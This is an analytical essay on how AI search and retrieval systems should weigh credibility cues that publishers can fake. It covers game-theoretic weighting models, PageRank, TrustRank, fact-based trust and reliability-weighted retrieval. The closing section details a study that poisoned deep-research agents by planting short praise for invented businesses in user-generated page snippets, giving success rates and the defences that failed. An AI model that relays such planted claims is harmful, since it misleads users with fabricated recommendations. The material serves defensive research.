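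Goldman proves that a second source adds no evidence if it is equally likely to repeat the first source's claim whether the claim is true or false. Suppose that one source's support for a claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that a second source repeats 80% of what the first one says, true or false. The second source's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 80%, or 1, so the two sources together still have a ratio of 3. Levy objects that people hardly ever repeat things so blindly, since even young children reject claims that strike them as implausible. But a good deal of the agreement on the web is pasted text, which reproduces a claim however implausible it is.

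A model that ignored every cue that can be faked would have to ignore relevance and repetition too. It could ignore repetition, at least when the copies are easy to spot, but it can't ignore relevance, because a page about something else doesn't answer the question.

The remaining cue is the source. A service could search only vetted sites, and then it wouldn't need to judge the text at all. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* describes the tradeoff between a vetted collection, which can be trusted but doesn't cover every question, and the open web, which has something on nearly everything but varies widely in quality. A public health service may accept limited coverage, but a general chatbot can't turn away everyone with an unusual question.

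Scoring sites by type covers more sites than vetting them one by one, but it makes its own mistakes. In the tests in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the method did worse on some queries than ordinary search without reliability scores. The paper concludes that a source score needs to be combined with a credibility signal from the content, and adds that an adversary might put a high-reliability label on misleading material. So even a system that judges sources needs some evidence from the text, and nearly all of that evidence is easy to fake.

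## How much weight should a fakeable cue get?

A language model can't do without cues that publishers can fake, so its developers need some idea of how far to trust them. Frankel and Kartik work this out for a single cue, and their reasoning about search engines also applies to a model that decides how much to believe a page.

### A page, a cue and a publisher

Suppose the cue comes in degrees, such as how thoroughly a page seems to cite its sources. A page has true quality η (eta) and displays an amount *x* of the cue. If publishers had nothing to gain from the cue, *x* would equal η. In practice they do gain from it, and they differ in gaming ability, γ (gamma), which covers the skill, budget and willingness to optimize their pages. The reader, a person or a machine, sees only *x* and sets trust in the page at β*x* + β₀, where the weight β is how strongly trust responds to the cue and β₀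 is a constant that applies to all pages.

A publisher responds to this rule by displaying

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where *m* is larger for cues that are easier to fake and for topics on which more is at stake. One way to get this formula is to suppose that the publisher gains 1 from each unit of trust and pays (*x* − η)²/(2*m*γ) to exaggerate. An extra unit of *x* then brings in β and costs (*x* − η)/(*m*γ), and these are equal when the exaggeration is *m*βγ. A heavier weight therefore causes more faking.

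The reader wants trust to match quality. The gap between them is

$$\beta x + \beta_0 - \eta = -(1-\beta)\eta + m\beta^2\gamma + \beta_0$$

The weight counts twice in the middle term, because it determines both how much the publisher exaggerates and how far the exaggeration moves the reader. The best β₀ cancels the average gap. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the average squared gap that remains, in units of the variance of η, is

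$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4, \qquad k = \frac{m\,\sigma_\gamma}{\sigma_\eta}$$

where σ<sub>γ</sub> and σ<sub>η</sub> are the standard deviations of gaming ability and quality. The first term is the cost of relying too little on a cue that does contain information, and the second is the damage from faking. The number *k* is the cue's manipulability: how far publishers can shift it relative to real differences in quality.

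In this model, gaming misleads the reader only when publishers differ in their ability to do it. If every publisher exaggerated by the same amount, the reader could subtract it. Suppose *k* and both standard deviations are 1, and two equally good pages have publishers whose gaming abilities are 1 above and 1 below the average. At a weight of 1, the better gamer's page displays 2 units more of the cue and gets 2 units more trust. At a weight of 0.5, it displays 1 unit more and gets half a unit more trust, so halving the weight cuts the undeserved trust to a quarter.

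(Subtraction doesn't work for a cue like the padlock, which a page either has or lacks. But Frankel and Kartik also examine a simple case in which the cue has an upper limit, and their main conclusion still holds there.)

### Why the best weight looks too low

The table shows what four ways of setting the weight lose when *k* is 1.

| Policy | Weight | Loss from relying too little on the cue | Loss from faking | Total |
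|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the cue | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it naively | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep re-estimating | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Naive trust comes from measuring the cue before anyone has a reason to fake it. The cue then matches quality perfectly, so the reader gives it full weight (β = 1). Publishers respond by faking it, and the reader ends up no better off than someone who ignores the cue.

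A more careful reader would collect new data after publishers have adapted and estimate the weight again. If the weight in use is β, the weight that the new data justify is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{1 + k^2\beta^2}$$

Starting from a weight of 1, the first estimate is 0.5. Publishers then fake the cue less, so it looks more reliable and the next estimate is 0.8. The next two are 0.61 and 0.73, and the estimates converge on 0.68. This is a fixed point, meaning that if models use this weight, estimating it again from the resulting data gives the same value.

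The best weight is lower still, at 0.59. The data would then justify 0.74, so anyone who examined the pages would conclude that the reader was underusing the cue. Frankel and Kartik explain why the lower weight is still better by dividing the loss into two parts, one from the cue being uninformative and one from using its information badly. At the fixed point, the entire loss of 0.32 comes from the cue being uninformative. Lowering the weight to 0.59 reduces that part to 0.26, because publishers fake less, and adds 0.03 from using the information badly. A small cut from the fixed point adds almost nothing to the second part, since the fixed point is the best use of the data and the loss is flat around a minimum, but the drop in faking reduces the first part right away.

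The lower weight works only if the reader commits to it. A reader who sets it at 0.59 and then refits it to the latest data will drift back to 0.68, and faking will increase. The benefit of commitment is modest, though. Allowing for faking without commitment cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, and commitment lowers it only a little further, to 0.29.

### Easier and harder cues

When *k* is 3, naive trust has a loss of 9, compared with 1 for ignoring the cue. The best weight is one third, which gives a loss of (2/3)² + 9 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.56. So even a cue this easy to fake can cut the loss by nearly half compared with ignoring it, if the reader gives it a third of the naive weight.

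| *k* | Loss, naive trust | Weight, fixed point | Loss, fixed point | Weight, best rule | Loss, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

As *k* shrinks towards 0, the faking term vanishes and the best weight rises to 1. As *k* grows, the best weight falls towards 0, because even slight trust triggers a lot of faking relative to the real differences between pages. It never reaches 0, because raising the weight from 0 to a tiny amount *w* reduces the first term of the loss by about 2*w* and adds only *k*²*w*⁴ to the second. At *k* = 100 the best weight is still about 0.04, though a developer who ignored the cue would lose very little.

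Re-estimation also becomes less dependable as *k* grows. Above *k* = 2, a reader who starts from naive trust and replaces the old weight with each new estimate never settles on a weight. At *k* = 3, the weight ends up swinging between about 0.87 and 0.13. When it is high, publishers fake heavily and the loss is about 5.2. The loss falls to about 0.76 when the weight is low, which is still worse than the steady 0.56 of the best rule. Averaging over several rounds would dampen the swings.

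Nobody has measured *k* for references or neutral tone on the web, so a developer would have to guess. It seems safer to guess that a cue is easy to fake, because underestimating *k* adds more loss than overestimating it. If *k* is really 1 and the developer uses the weight for *k* = 3, the loss is 0.46 instead of 0.29. If *k* is really 3 and the developer uses the weight for *k* = 1, the loss is 1.26 instead of 0.56, which is worse than ignoring the cue.

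Chatbots have probably raised *m* a great deal for most textual cues. Their effect on *k* is less clear. They may have narrowed the differences in gaming ability by giving clumsy publishers the same polished prose as skilled ones, but publishers still differ in their willingness to invent references, and that difference is also part of σ<sub>γ</sub>.

### When the worst sources fake the most

The figures so far assume that good and bad publishers are equally good at gaming. With a correlation ρ (rho) between quality and gaming ability, the loss becomes

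$$(1-\beta)^2 + k^2\beta^4 - 2\rho k\beta^2(1-\beta)$$

Frankel and Kartik think a negative correlation between faking cues and quality is plausible for online shops, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. On the web, the correlation could be positive or negative. Supplement companies may employ people to optimize their pages, but large hospitals do too, and a nurse with a personal site doesn't.

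If ρ is −0.5, the best weight at *k* = 1 falls from 0.59 to 0.56, and its loss rises from 0.29 to 0.43. At *k* = 3, the best weight falls from 0.33 to 0.25, and its loss rises from 0.56 to 0.74. The fixed point at *k* = 1 is a weight of 0.76, with a loss of 0.53, so committing to the best weight reduces the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.03 before. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case, with ρ close to −1 and *k* just above 1/4, in which the fixed point does hardly better than ignoring the cue and the best rule is almost perfect.

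The best weight for a cue can rise when bad publishers fake it more. This happens if *k* is below 3/4, and the weight goes above 1 if 2*k* is less than −ρ. Mild faking narrows the visible gap between good and bad pages without closing it, so a reader gets closer to the truth by treating the gap as larger than it looks. This effect is unlikely to matter for cues that anyone with a chatbot can add in a minute, where *k* is presumably large.

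### Several cues at once

Real pages display many cues. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this kind of model to several features, each with its own level when nobody fakes it and its own degree of difficulty to fake. In one version, each feature is a noisy guide to quality even without faking, which is more realistic than the perfect cue above.

Here is a case with two cues and invented numbers. Quality has a variance of 1, and each cue equals quality plus an unrelated error, also with a variance of 1. Nobody can fake the costly cue, which gets weight *a*. Publishers can fake the cheap one, which gets weight *b*, and their ability to do so has a standard deviation of 3. The reader's loss is

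$$(1-a-b)^2 + a^2 + b^2 + 9b^4$$

Without faking, the last term disappears, and the best weights are one third each, with a loss of 0.33. With faking, the best weights are about 0.39 for the hard-to-fake cue and 0.21 for the easy-to-fake one, with a loss of 0.37. Keeping both weights at one third gives a loss of 0.44. Dropping the easy-to-fake cue and giving the other a weight of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.50. In this case, a developer who dropped the easy-to-fake cue because publishers could fake it would do worse than one who ignored the possibility of faking.

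Ball also studies a weaker form of commitment, in which an intermediary combines the features into a score and the reader sees only the score, as when FICO produces credit scores for banks. The reader then can't re-weight the individual features. The score still has to be right on average, or the reader would adjust for it, so if it gives some features less weight than the data would justify, it must give others more. Ball finds that the score most underweights features that would be accurate without distortion but that people differ greatly in their ability to distort. Across Ball's three settings, distortion destroys less information the more the reader or intermediary can commit.

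A search step could do the same for a language model by passing on one reliability score per page instead of the page's date, author and link counts. The model would still see some cues, because it has to read the passage to answer from it. The search step could leave out references, but not a neutral tone, which is part of the text. The method also needs several features to combine, because a linear score based on only one reveals that feature completely.

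### A field test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested such a rule on people instead of web pages in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018; results in the 2023 version). They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated lenders that set credit limits from phone data. Customers have learned to game such lenders. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approval patterns and took $30,000 in a day.

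In the early weeks, the app paid people for one behaviour at a time, such as 12 shillings per incoming call, up to a limit of 250. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake and how much people differed in their ability to fake. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

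They then trained two kinds of rule to guess, among other things, whether somebody had a high income. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors. The robust rule also used LASSO but predicted how people would change their behaviour once the rule was in force. It reduced the weight on outgoing calls only a little, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents a call, but shrank the weight on outgoing texts, which are much easier to fake, from −0.395 to −0.107 cents. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners, and the app showed some of them the exact formula and a calculator.

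Among participants who could see the formula, the standard rule's typical error was $3.68 and the robust rule's was $3.48, an improvement of 5%. The improvement averaged 4% over income and a similar challenge about intelligence, and 12% over all the outcomes in the study. On data from before anybody had a reason to fake, discounting made the robust rule slightly worse, by about one cent. Disclosing the formula reduced the standard rules' performance by 17% on average and the robust rules' by 6%.

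This is evidence that anticipating manipulation works in practice, but it is not strong evidence about how much it helps. The income comparison under disclosure uses only 90 participant-weeks for one rule and 74 for the other. Phone data also accounted for less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so there was little information for either rule to preserve.

The researchers used simulations to compare their method with two simpler ones. Dropping the behaviours that were easiest to fake sometimes made predictions worse because some were also among the most useful, and in extreme cases no worthwhile predictor remained. Retraining the standard rule after each round of gaming helped for about four rounds, but then performance declined, and for intelligence it eventually fell below where it had started. In another simulation with three cues, retraining kept switching between high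 and low weights on the cue that was easiest to fake, much as the formula above does when *k* is 3. The retrained rule's squared error was in the hundreds or thousands in every reported round, compared with 1.94 for the robust rule.

They measured manipulability by paying people at random to change one behaviour, which would be harder to do across the whole web. They also surveyed 171 people, from researchers to online workers, who generally underestimated how hard the behaviours were to fake. These estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Using them in the robust method still improved its simulated performance considerably for one of the two outcomes and barely harmed the other. So a developer who only ranks cues by how easy they look to fake may get some of the benefit.

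### Secret and random weights

Developers could keep the weights secret instead of lowering them. In the Kenyan experiment, people who knew the target but not the formula didn't change their behaviour significantly, and often moved in the wrong direction. But they had only a week and, unlike publishers, couldn't test the rule during that time. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) argue that secrecy is impractical because some information is bound to leak and the public increasingly expects such rules to be open.

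Randomness can keep a cue useful even when it can be faked. Suppose that half of all pages are reliable and have references, and the other half are unreliable and have none. Adding references costs an unreliable publisher half of what it would gain if a reader believed the page. If readers believe only pages with references, every page will soon have them, and readers will be right half the time, no better than if they believed everything or nothing. Now suppose a reader always believes pages with references and tosses a coin for the rest. Adding references raises an unreliable page's chance of being believed from 50% to 100%, but the publisher's gain only equals the cost, so it doesn't add them. The reader is then right about all the reliable pages and half of the unreliable ones, or 75% of pages.

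This too requires commitment. Once nobody is faking references, the reader could be right every time by rejecting all pages without them, but publishers would then start faking them. Braverman and Garg show that every random rule that beats the best fixed rule is unstable in this way. With several readers, each has even less reason to keep choosing at random for the benefit of all.

A language model probably doesn't need the coin. In the example, the coin works by shrinking the reward for adding references, and a model that can partially trust a page can get the same effect by giving the references less weight. Ball's result supports this, since adding randomness doesn't help when scores are graded and linear. Randomness is useful mainly where a system must accept or reject outright. Braverman and Garg prefer to make the signal itself noisier, for instance by restricting what information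 the judge receives. They argue that it is easier to commit to not having information than to commit to ignoring it.

### How well this fits a language model

A language model learns β in training, and nobody sets it directly. In Song and colleagues' experiment with invented source names, training amounted to estimating β from data. If the data predate the faking, the model will trust the cue naively. If developers keep retraining on recent pages labelled with reliable verdicts, β will approach the fixed point or oscillate around it. Neither procedure leads to the lower weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend.

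Developers could aim for it deliberately. With quality and gaming ability uncorrelated, the best weight satisfies

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + 2k^2\beta^2}$$

which is the formula for the fixed point with the faking term doubled. The best weight is therefore the one that a reader would estimate from data in which the variance of the exaggerations was twice as large as it really is. In training, this would mean adding more faked cues to the examples than developers expect on the live web. The recipe holds exactly only in the formal model, but the direction is probably right more generally, and it would work with ordinary training methods.

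Competition makes restraint harder. Publishers have many audiences, so they respond to something like the average weight. Suppose that *k* is 1 and every provider uses the fixed-point weight of 0.68, for a loss of 0.32. If one small provider lowers its weight to 0.59, publishers won't change what they do, and the provider's own loss will rise to 0.33. If all the providers lowered their weights to 0.59, each would lose 0.29. But then a small provider could go back to trusting the data, use 0.74 and lose only 0.26, because the others' lower weights would still limit faking. Frankel and Kartik therefore read the fixed point as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as advice to a dominant company such as Google, or as a reason for governments to intervene.

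A large provider has a somewhat different incentive because its own choice of weight influences publishers. If four equally large providers each took this influence into account, each would choose a weight of about 0.65, without any agreement between them. Each would have a loss of 0.30, slightly lower than at the fixed point.

The formal model also assumes that faking produces nothing of value. Frankel and Kartik note that a reader who values the effort itself should give the cue more weight. This would apply where publishers respond by adding genuine sources. Squared error is another simplification, because it counts trusting a bad page and doubting a good one as equally serious, which few people would accept for medical advice.

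A language model's trust in its sources isn't linear, either. A tool cites some pages and leaves out the rest, and an answer to a yes-or-no question goes one way or the other. Frankel and Kartik expect that well-chosen nonlinear rules would typically do better than linear ones. But nobody has designed the nonlinearity in a language model with faking in mind, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that a sharp cut-off gives publishers just below it a strong reason to fake their way over.

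Such rules may also keep publishers from settling on a final version of their documents. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who edit their documents to win attribution in AI answers, with a penalty that grows as they depart from what they originally wanted to write. If all the credit goes to the document closest to the answer, there may be no stable outcome, and publishers can go on rewriting forever. Dekel and colleagues prove that the process always settles only for a fairly narrow family of linear rules, although in simulations it usually settled under rules that shared the credit more smoothly. But in some simulations, the stable rules produced significantly lower welfare for users or publishers.

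Publishers also compete with each other, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model the trust a page gets doesn't depend on its rivals. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes a system that looks at competing pages before choosing how to rewrite a page. The system outperformed 17 methods that ignore the competition. A publisher with such a tool will not simply exaggerate a cue in proportion to its weight.

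Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, come closest to modelling an actual AI search tool. In their game, publishers see the tool's previous defences and rewrite their pages, and the tool compares the old and new versions to infer what the publishers are doing. The tool's best penalty for manipulation gets weaker as quality and manipulation become more correlated, because it then penalizes good pages too, and past a certain correlation the best penalty is zero.

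They simulated five rounds of this game with several small commercial models. In the shopping test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, removing suspicious pages cut the rewritten pages' visibility by 50.2%, but left them 50.8% below the level they would have had without any rewriting. Warning the model about manipulation had almost no effect. The best method penalized suspicious rewriting and gave credit for bringing out facts that the older version of the page already supported. It cut visibility by 14.4% and left the pages 2.2% above their original level. On a score that adds the two measures, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points over nine tests. Weighting the two measures equally is a choice, and removing suspicious pages scores higher if suppressing manipulation is nearly all that matters.

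When Xu and colleagues told the simulated publisher the rule for earning credit, the method's score dropped but stayed well above the warning's, because the easiest way to earn credit was to add facts that the tool could confirm. Credit for signs of authority would have gone mostly to claims that nobody could verify. The method still has a serious gap. It compares a page with its own earlier version, so a page that was false from the start can earn credit for stating its falsehoods more clearly.

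## Which cues are harder to fake?

The easier a cue is to fake, the less weight it should get, so developers need some idea of which cues are hard to fake. Search engine developers have been looking for such cues since the 1990s. Early search engines judged a page only by its own content, including the keywords meta tag, a line in the page's code where the owner could list its subjects. Visitors never saw this line, so owners stuffed it with words that were often irrelevant to the page. Google (2009) gives the example of a site owner who adds another company's name to the tag on his own site. Google had been ignoring the tag for years by then, and it later added a note to the post saying that it still doesn't support the tag.

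### Links from other sites

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that described the first version of Google, reported that such tags had largely failed because people abuse any text that readers don't see. Their alternative, PageRank, relies on links from other pages, which a site's owner can't simply type in. The score of a page A is

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

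where *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>n</sub> are the pages that link to A, *C*(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d* is usually 0.85. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Because every score depends on other scores, a program starts from a guess and recalculates them all until they stop changing.

A page with a score of 10 and 20 links passes on 0.85 × 10/20, or 0.425, through each link. Getting one of those links normally means persuading the page's owner. But the formula also gives every page 0.15, even a page that nobody links to. If such a page has only one outgoing link, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. Four of these pages linking to the same target raise its score more than a link from the page with a score of 10, and a thousand raise it by about 127. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm, and it costs little more than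 the hosting.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) reports a study of how highly spam sites ranked. The researchers sorted the 31 million sites in the AltaVista search engine's index into 20 tiers by PageRank and examined 50 sites from each. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sites in the second tier, which covered ranks 87 to 751, and half of those in the ninth and tenth tiers. One researcher made all the judgements after learning how search companies' experts identified spam.

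Their method, TrustRank, uses nearly the same formula but gives the free score only to a small set of sites that a person has checked, so a thousand empty pages have nothing to pass on. Brin and Page had already suggested giving the free score to one page or a chosen group, and thought this could make the system nearly impossible to mislead. To choose the starting set, Gyöngyi and colleagues listed the 25,000 sites from which trust would spread furthest, and found many spam sites near the top. Spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its links, to make their sites look like useful hubs. The team dropped every site missing from the major directories, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178, all controlled by an identifiable organisation such as a university or a company.

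The top five tiers of sites ranked by TrustRank contained virtually no spam. To get there, a spammer needs a link from a site that can be reached by following links from trusted sites, which is harder to arrange than a link farm but not impossible. Spammers posted links in the comments on good but unmoderated message boards. They also built honey pots, which offered something useful, such as copies of software documentation, so that honest people would link to them, and hid links to spam on the same pages. TrustRank also can't distinguish between sites that have no incoming links. More than a third of the sites in the index had none and scored zero, so a nurse's accurate but obscure site would get the same score as an obscure bad one.

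### A record of correct facts

Links measure popularity more directly than accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a research project at Google, scored sites by whether their facts are correct. Software extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages in the form of a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". Nobody could check them all by hand, so the method estimates the accuracy of facts and sites together. A fact is probably right if accurate sites state it, and a site is probably accurate if the facts it states are right.

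The core step is a weighted vote. If a site with accuracy *A* gives the right value with probability *A* and otherwise gives one of *n* wrong values at random, then each site that states a value multiplies the odds on that value by *nA*/(1 − *A*). Every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, so with ten possible wrong values the multiplier is 40. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, so the odds in favour of American are 40<sup>4</sup> to 40<sup>2</sup>, or 1,600 to 1. The program then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states, which lowers the scores of the two sites that were probably wrong, and runs the vote again with the new accuracies. Once the accuracies differ, one accurate site can outweigh several less accurate ones. A site at 0.95 has a multiplier of 190, while two sites at 0.5 have multipliers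 of 10 each, or 100 combined.

(The software misread pages far more often than the pages themselves were wrong. The full method therefore also estimates whether a page really states the fact that the software found on it.)

The accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also hand-checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

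To forge a record like this, a manipulator has to publish many true statements, which takes little work if they are copied from another site. Dong and colleagues name scraped sites as an unsolved problem. The statements can also be trivial. Twelve of the 100 sites failed the hand check because they had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site listing the films' language as Hindi. A good record also doesn't protect against a single well-placed lie, since a site with 999 correct facts and one paid falsehood is still 99.9% accurate.

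The other weakness is coverage. The software found at least five usable facts on only 5.6 million of 26 million websites. These are facts like nationalities and dates of birth, which can be written as a subject, a property and a value. A claim that a supplement relieves joint pain is harder to write that way.

### Agreement, and pages that copy

The vote assumes that sites make their mistakes independently. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so each one multiplies the odds on its answer by 4. Four sources say Yes and two say No. If all six are independent, the odds in favour of Yes are 4<sup>4</sup> to 4<sup>2</sup>, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. But if the four Yes pages all copied one original, they count as one source, as in Goldman's argument about repetition. The odds are then 4 to 16, and the probability of Yes drops to 20%.

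*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions two false reports that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying, to a degree. Two sources that agree on a true value give little evidence of copying, because there is only one true value. But there are many possible false values, so two sources that give the same one probably did not arrive at it independently. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, describe five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is entirely correct, and two others copy from a third that has several errors. A simple majority vote gets the employers of three of the five researchers wrong.

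Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each fact has ten possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under their formula, each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 40, and each disagreement divides them by 5. In the example, this identifies the copiers. The program then gives their votes little weight, which corrects two of the three mistakes. Giving more weight to the most accurate source corrects the third.

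A manipulator can use the same arithmetic to make copies look independent. Two planted pages that share one falsehood but differ in two unimportant details have a combined factor of 40/25, or 1.6, which is hardly suspicious. A chatbot can vary the details of twenty articles in minutes, a job that used to take a writer days. Checking for copies is also slow on a large scale. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that existing techniques could make finding the truth ten to a hundred times slower, so they looked for faster ones. Agreement is therefore hard to fake only when a reader has a separate reason to think the sources are independent, such as different owners or original evidence.

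### Estimating reliability during retrieval

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of a joint estimate to language models. Their system keeps each source's documents separate and has a model answer a set of test questions using one source at a time. It takes a vote on each question, scores each source by how often its answers match the winning answers, and repeats the vote with more weight on the higher-scoring sources. Answers of "I don't know" don't count against a source. When a user asks something, the system checks sources in order of estimated reliability, starting with the highest, and stops once it has found four with relevant information.

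One test question asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. With six sources, a source's weight is six times its estimated reliability, minus 1. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimates of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.48. The source that gave 2017 had an estimate of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so the weighted vote correctly chose 2017.

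In simulations where sources differed in reliability, weighting them by estimated reliability consistently beat ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting. With nine sources, some of them right only 10% of the time, majority voting got much worse once more than four were unreliable, while weighted voting stayed accurate. Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real people, judging their claims from Google news results. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, against 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The figures were 54% against 61% for another politician, and 66% against 74% for an account on X that posts breaking news. Verdicts on single claims were 95% and 93% accurate for the politicians but 80% for the X account, because fewer articles had covered its posts. The researchers expect the same difficulty with specialised topics. Those are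 also the topics where a manipulator faces the fewest competing sources.

The method depends on its first vote, in which all sources count equally. Suppose six of nine sites belong to the same company and give the same false answer to every test question, while three honest sites give the true one. The false answer wins every vote six to three. The company's sites then get a reliability of 100% and a weight of 8, the honest ones get 0% and a weight of −1, and further rounds can't correct this. If the six sites had each given a different false answer, the three honest sites would have won every vote. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source may start publishing falsehoods, for example after its account is hacked, and that the estimates won't reflect this until the next update.

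### What a host's name covers

The age and reputation of a web domain are only partly hard to fake. Nobody can make a new domain ten years old, and in the data-void experiment, planted pages on new sites appeared far less often in Gemini's answers than those on an established domain. But a manipulator can buy an old domain whose owner has let it lapse. Liu and colleagues' experiments also showed that a manipulator can get a well-known address just by opening an account on a popular platform. Age is also weak evidence in itself, because it proves only that somebody kept paying the registration fee.

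In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, from cancelling a Comcast subscription to choosing antivirus software. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites like Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The same pages often came up for related questions. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons. So an attacker only needs to find a page that turns up for most phrasings of a question.

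For each agent and topic, the researchers picked the user-editable page that had come up most often. They made up a business or product and added about 13 words of praise for it to the page's snippet, the short extract shown with each search result. Their software changed the snippet on its way from the search engine to the agent, and only if the search had already returned that page, so they posted nothing on the real web. One addition recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended" beside several real restaurants and cited the Reddit thread.

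The table shows the percentage of runs in which each thing happened after the researchers had edited a single page.

| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the edited page | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| Report cited the edited page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| Report named the invented entity | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Report named it, counting only runs where search returned the page | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

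The study's best-known figure, 38–51%, is in the last row. It is the share of reports that named the invented entity once the search had returned the edited page, though the paper's abstract describes it as the share that cited the text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the entity. Editing three pages per topic instead of one raised the 38–51% range to 42–62%.

The agents were harder to fool on some subjects. When STORM retrieved the edited page, it always recommended an invented roadside assistance service but never an invented cryptocurrency. OmniThink was the most resistant of the three agents, apparently because it passes on only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing. Longer planted texts fooled the agents more often, up to a point. On the Comcast topic, Co-STORM named the invention in 15% of its reports after exposure to eight planted words, and in all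 of them after exposure to about 20. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, and the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, they still named the invention in 30–53% of the exposed runs.

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of online groups about medical supplements reported that people were already trying this on them. The researchers then ran 460 questions based on posts in such groups through Co-STORM, with planted text mentioning a compound that doesn't exist. The compound came up in 10% of the reports, a lower rate than for the other topics, mainly because the questions were more varied and the planted text reached the agent in only 21.5% of runs.

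Some features of the set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search logs, whereas an outsider would have to guess at them by running searches. They didn't test how long such a comment would survive moderation, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports. Other features made the attack harder. The text always came at the end of the page, and the attacker never used fake upvotes to move it up. Triedman told Indicator that rehearsing an attack costs about two cents per run.

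Commercial agents may differ a lot in how exposed they are to planted falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack Google's and OpenAI's agents without posting falsehoods on the live web, so they instead counted how often each agent cited user-generated pages. Gemini Deep Research cited them 623 times, 12.1% of all its citations, while OpenAI's agent cited them only three times in 176 reports.

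The simplest defence is to drop all user-generated pages, which blocks the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this also makes reports worse, although the drop they measured in Co-STORM was small. A model's ratings of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, the number of citations fell from about 15 to 13, and the sources became slightly less varied. The researchers think the ratings mostly reflect writing quality and would miss the loss of first-hand experience. That seems plausible, because people asking how to cancel a subscription probably want to hear from somebody who has managed it.

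Two subtler filters failed. The first used a common method, flagging passages to which a language model assigns low probability, but the planted sentences were more fluent than the genuine comments around them, so it would have removed the genuine ones. The second compared the finished reports with clean versions, but one added recommendation hardly changes a report. The researchers estimated that having a model screen every user-generated page would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, but they didn't test how many planted texts it would catch.

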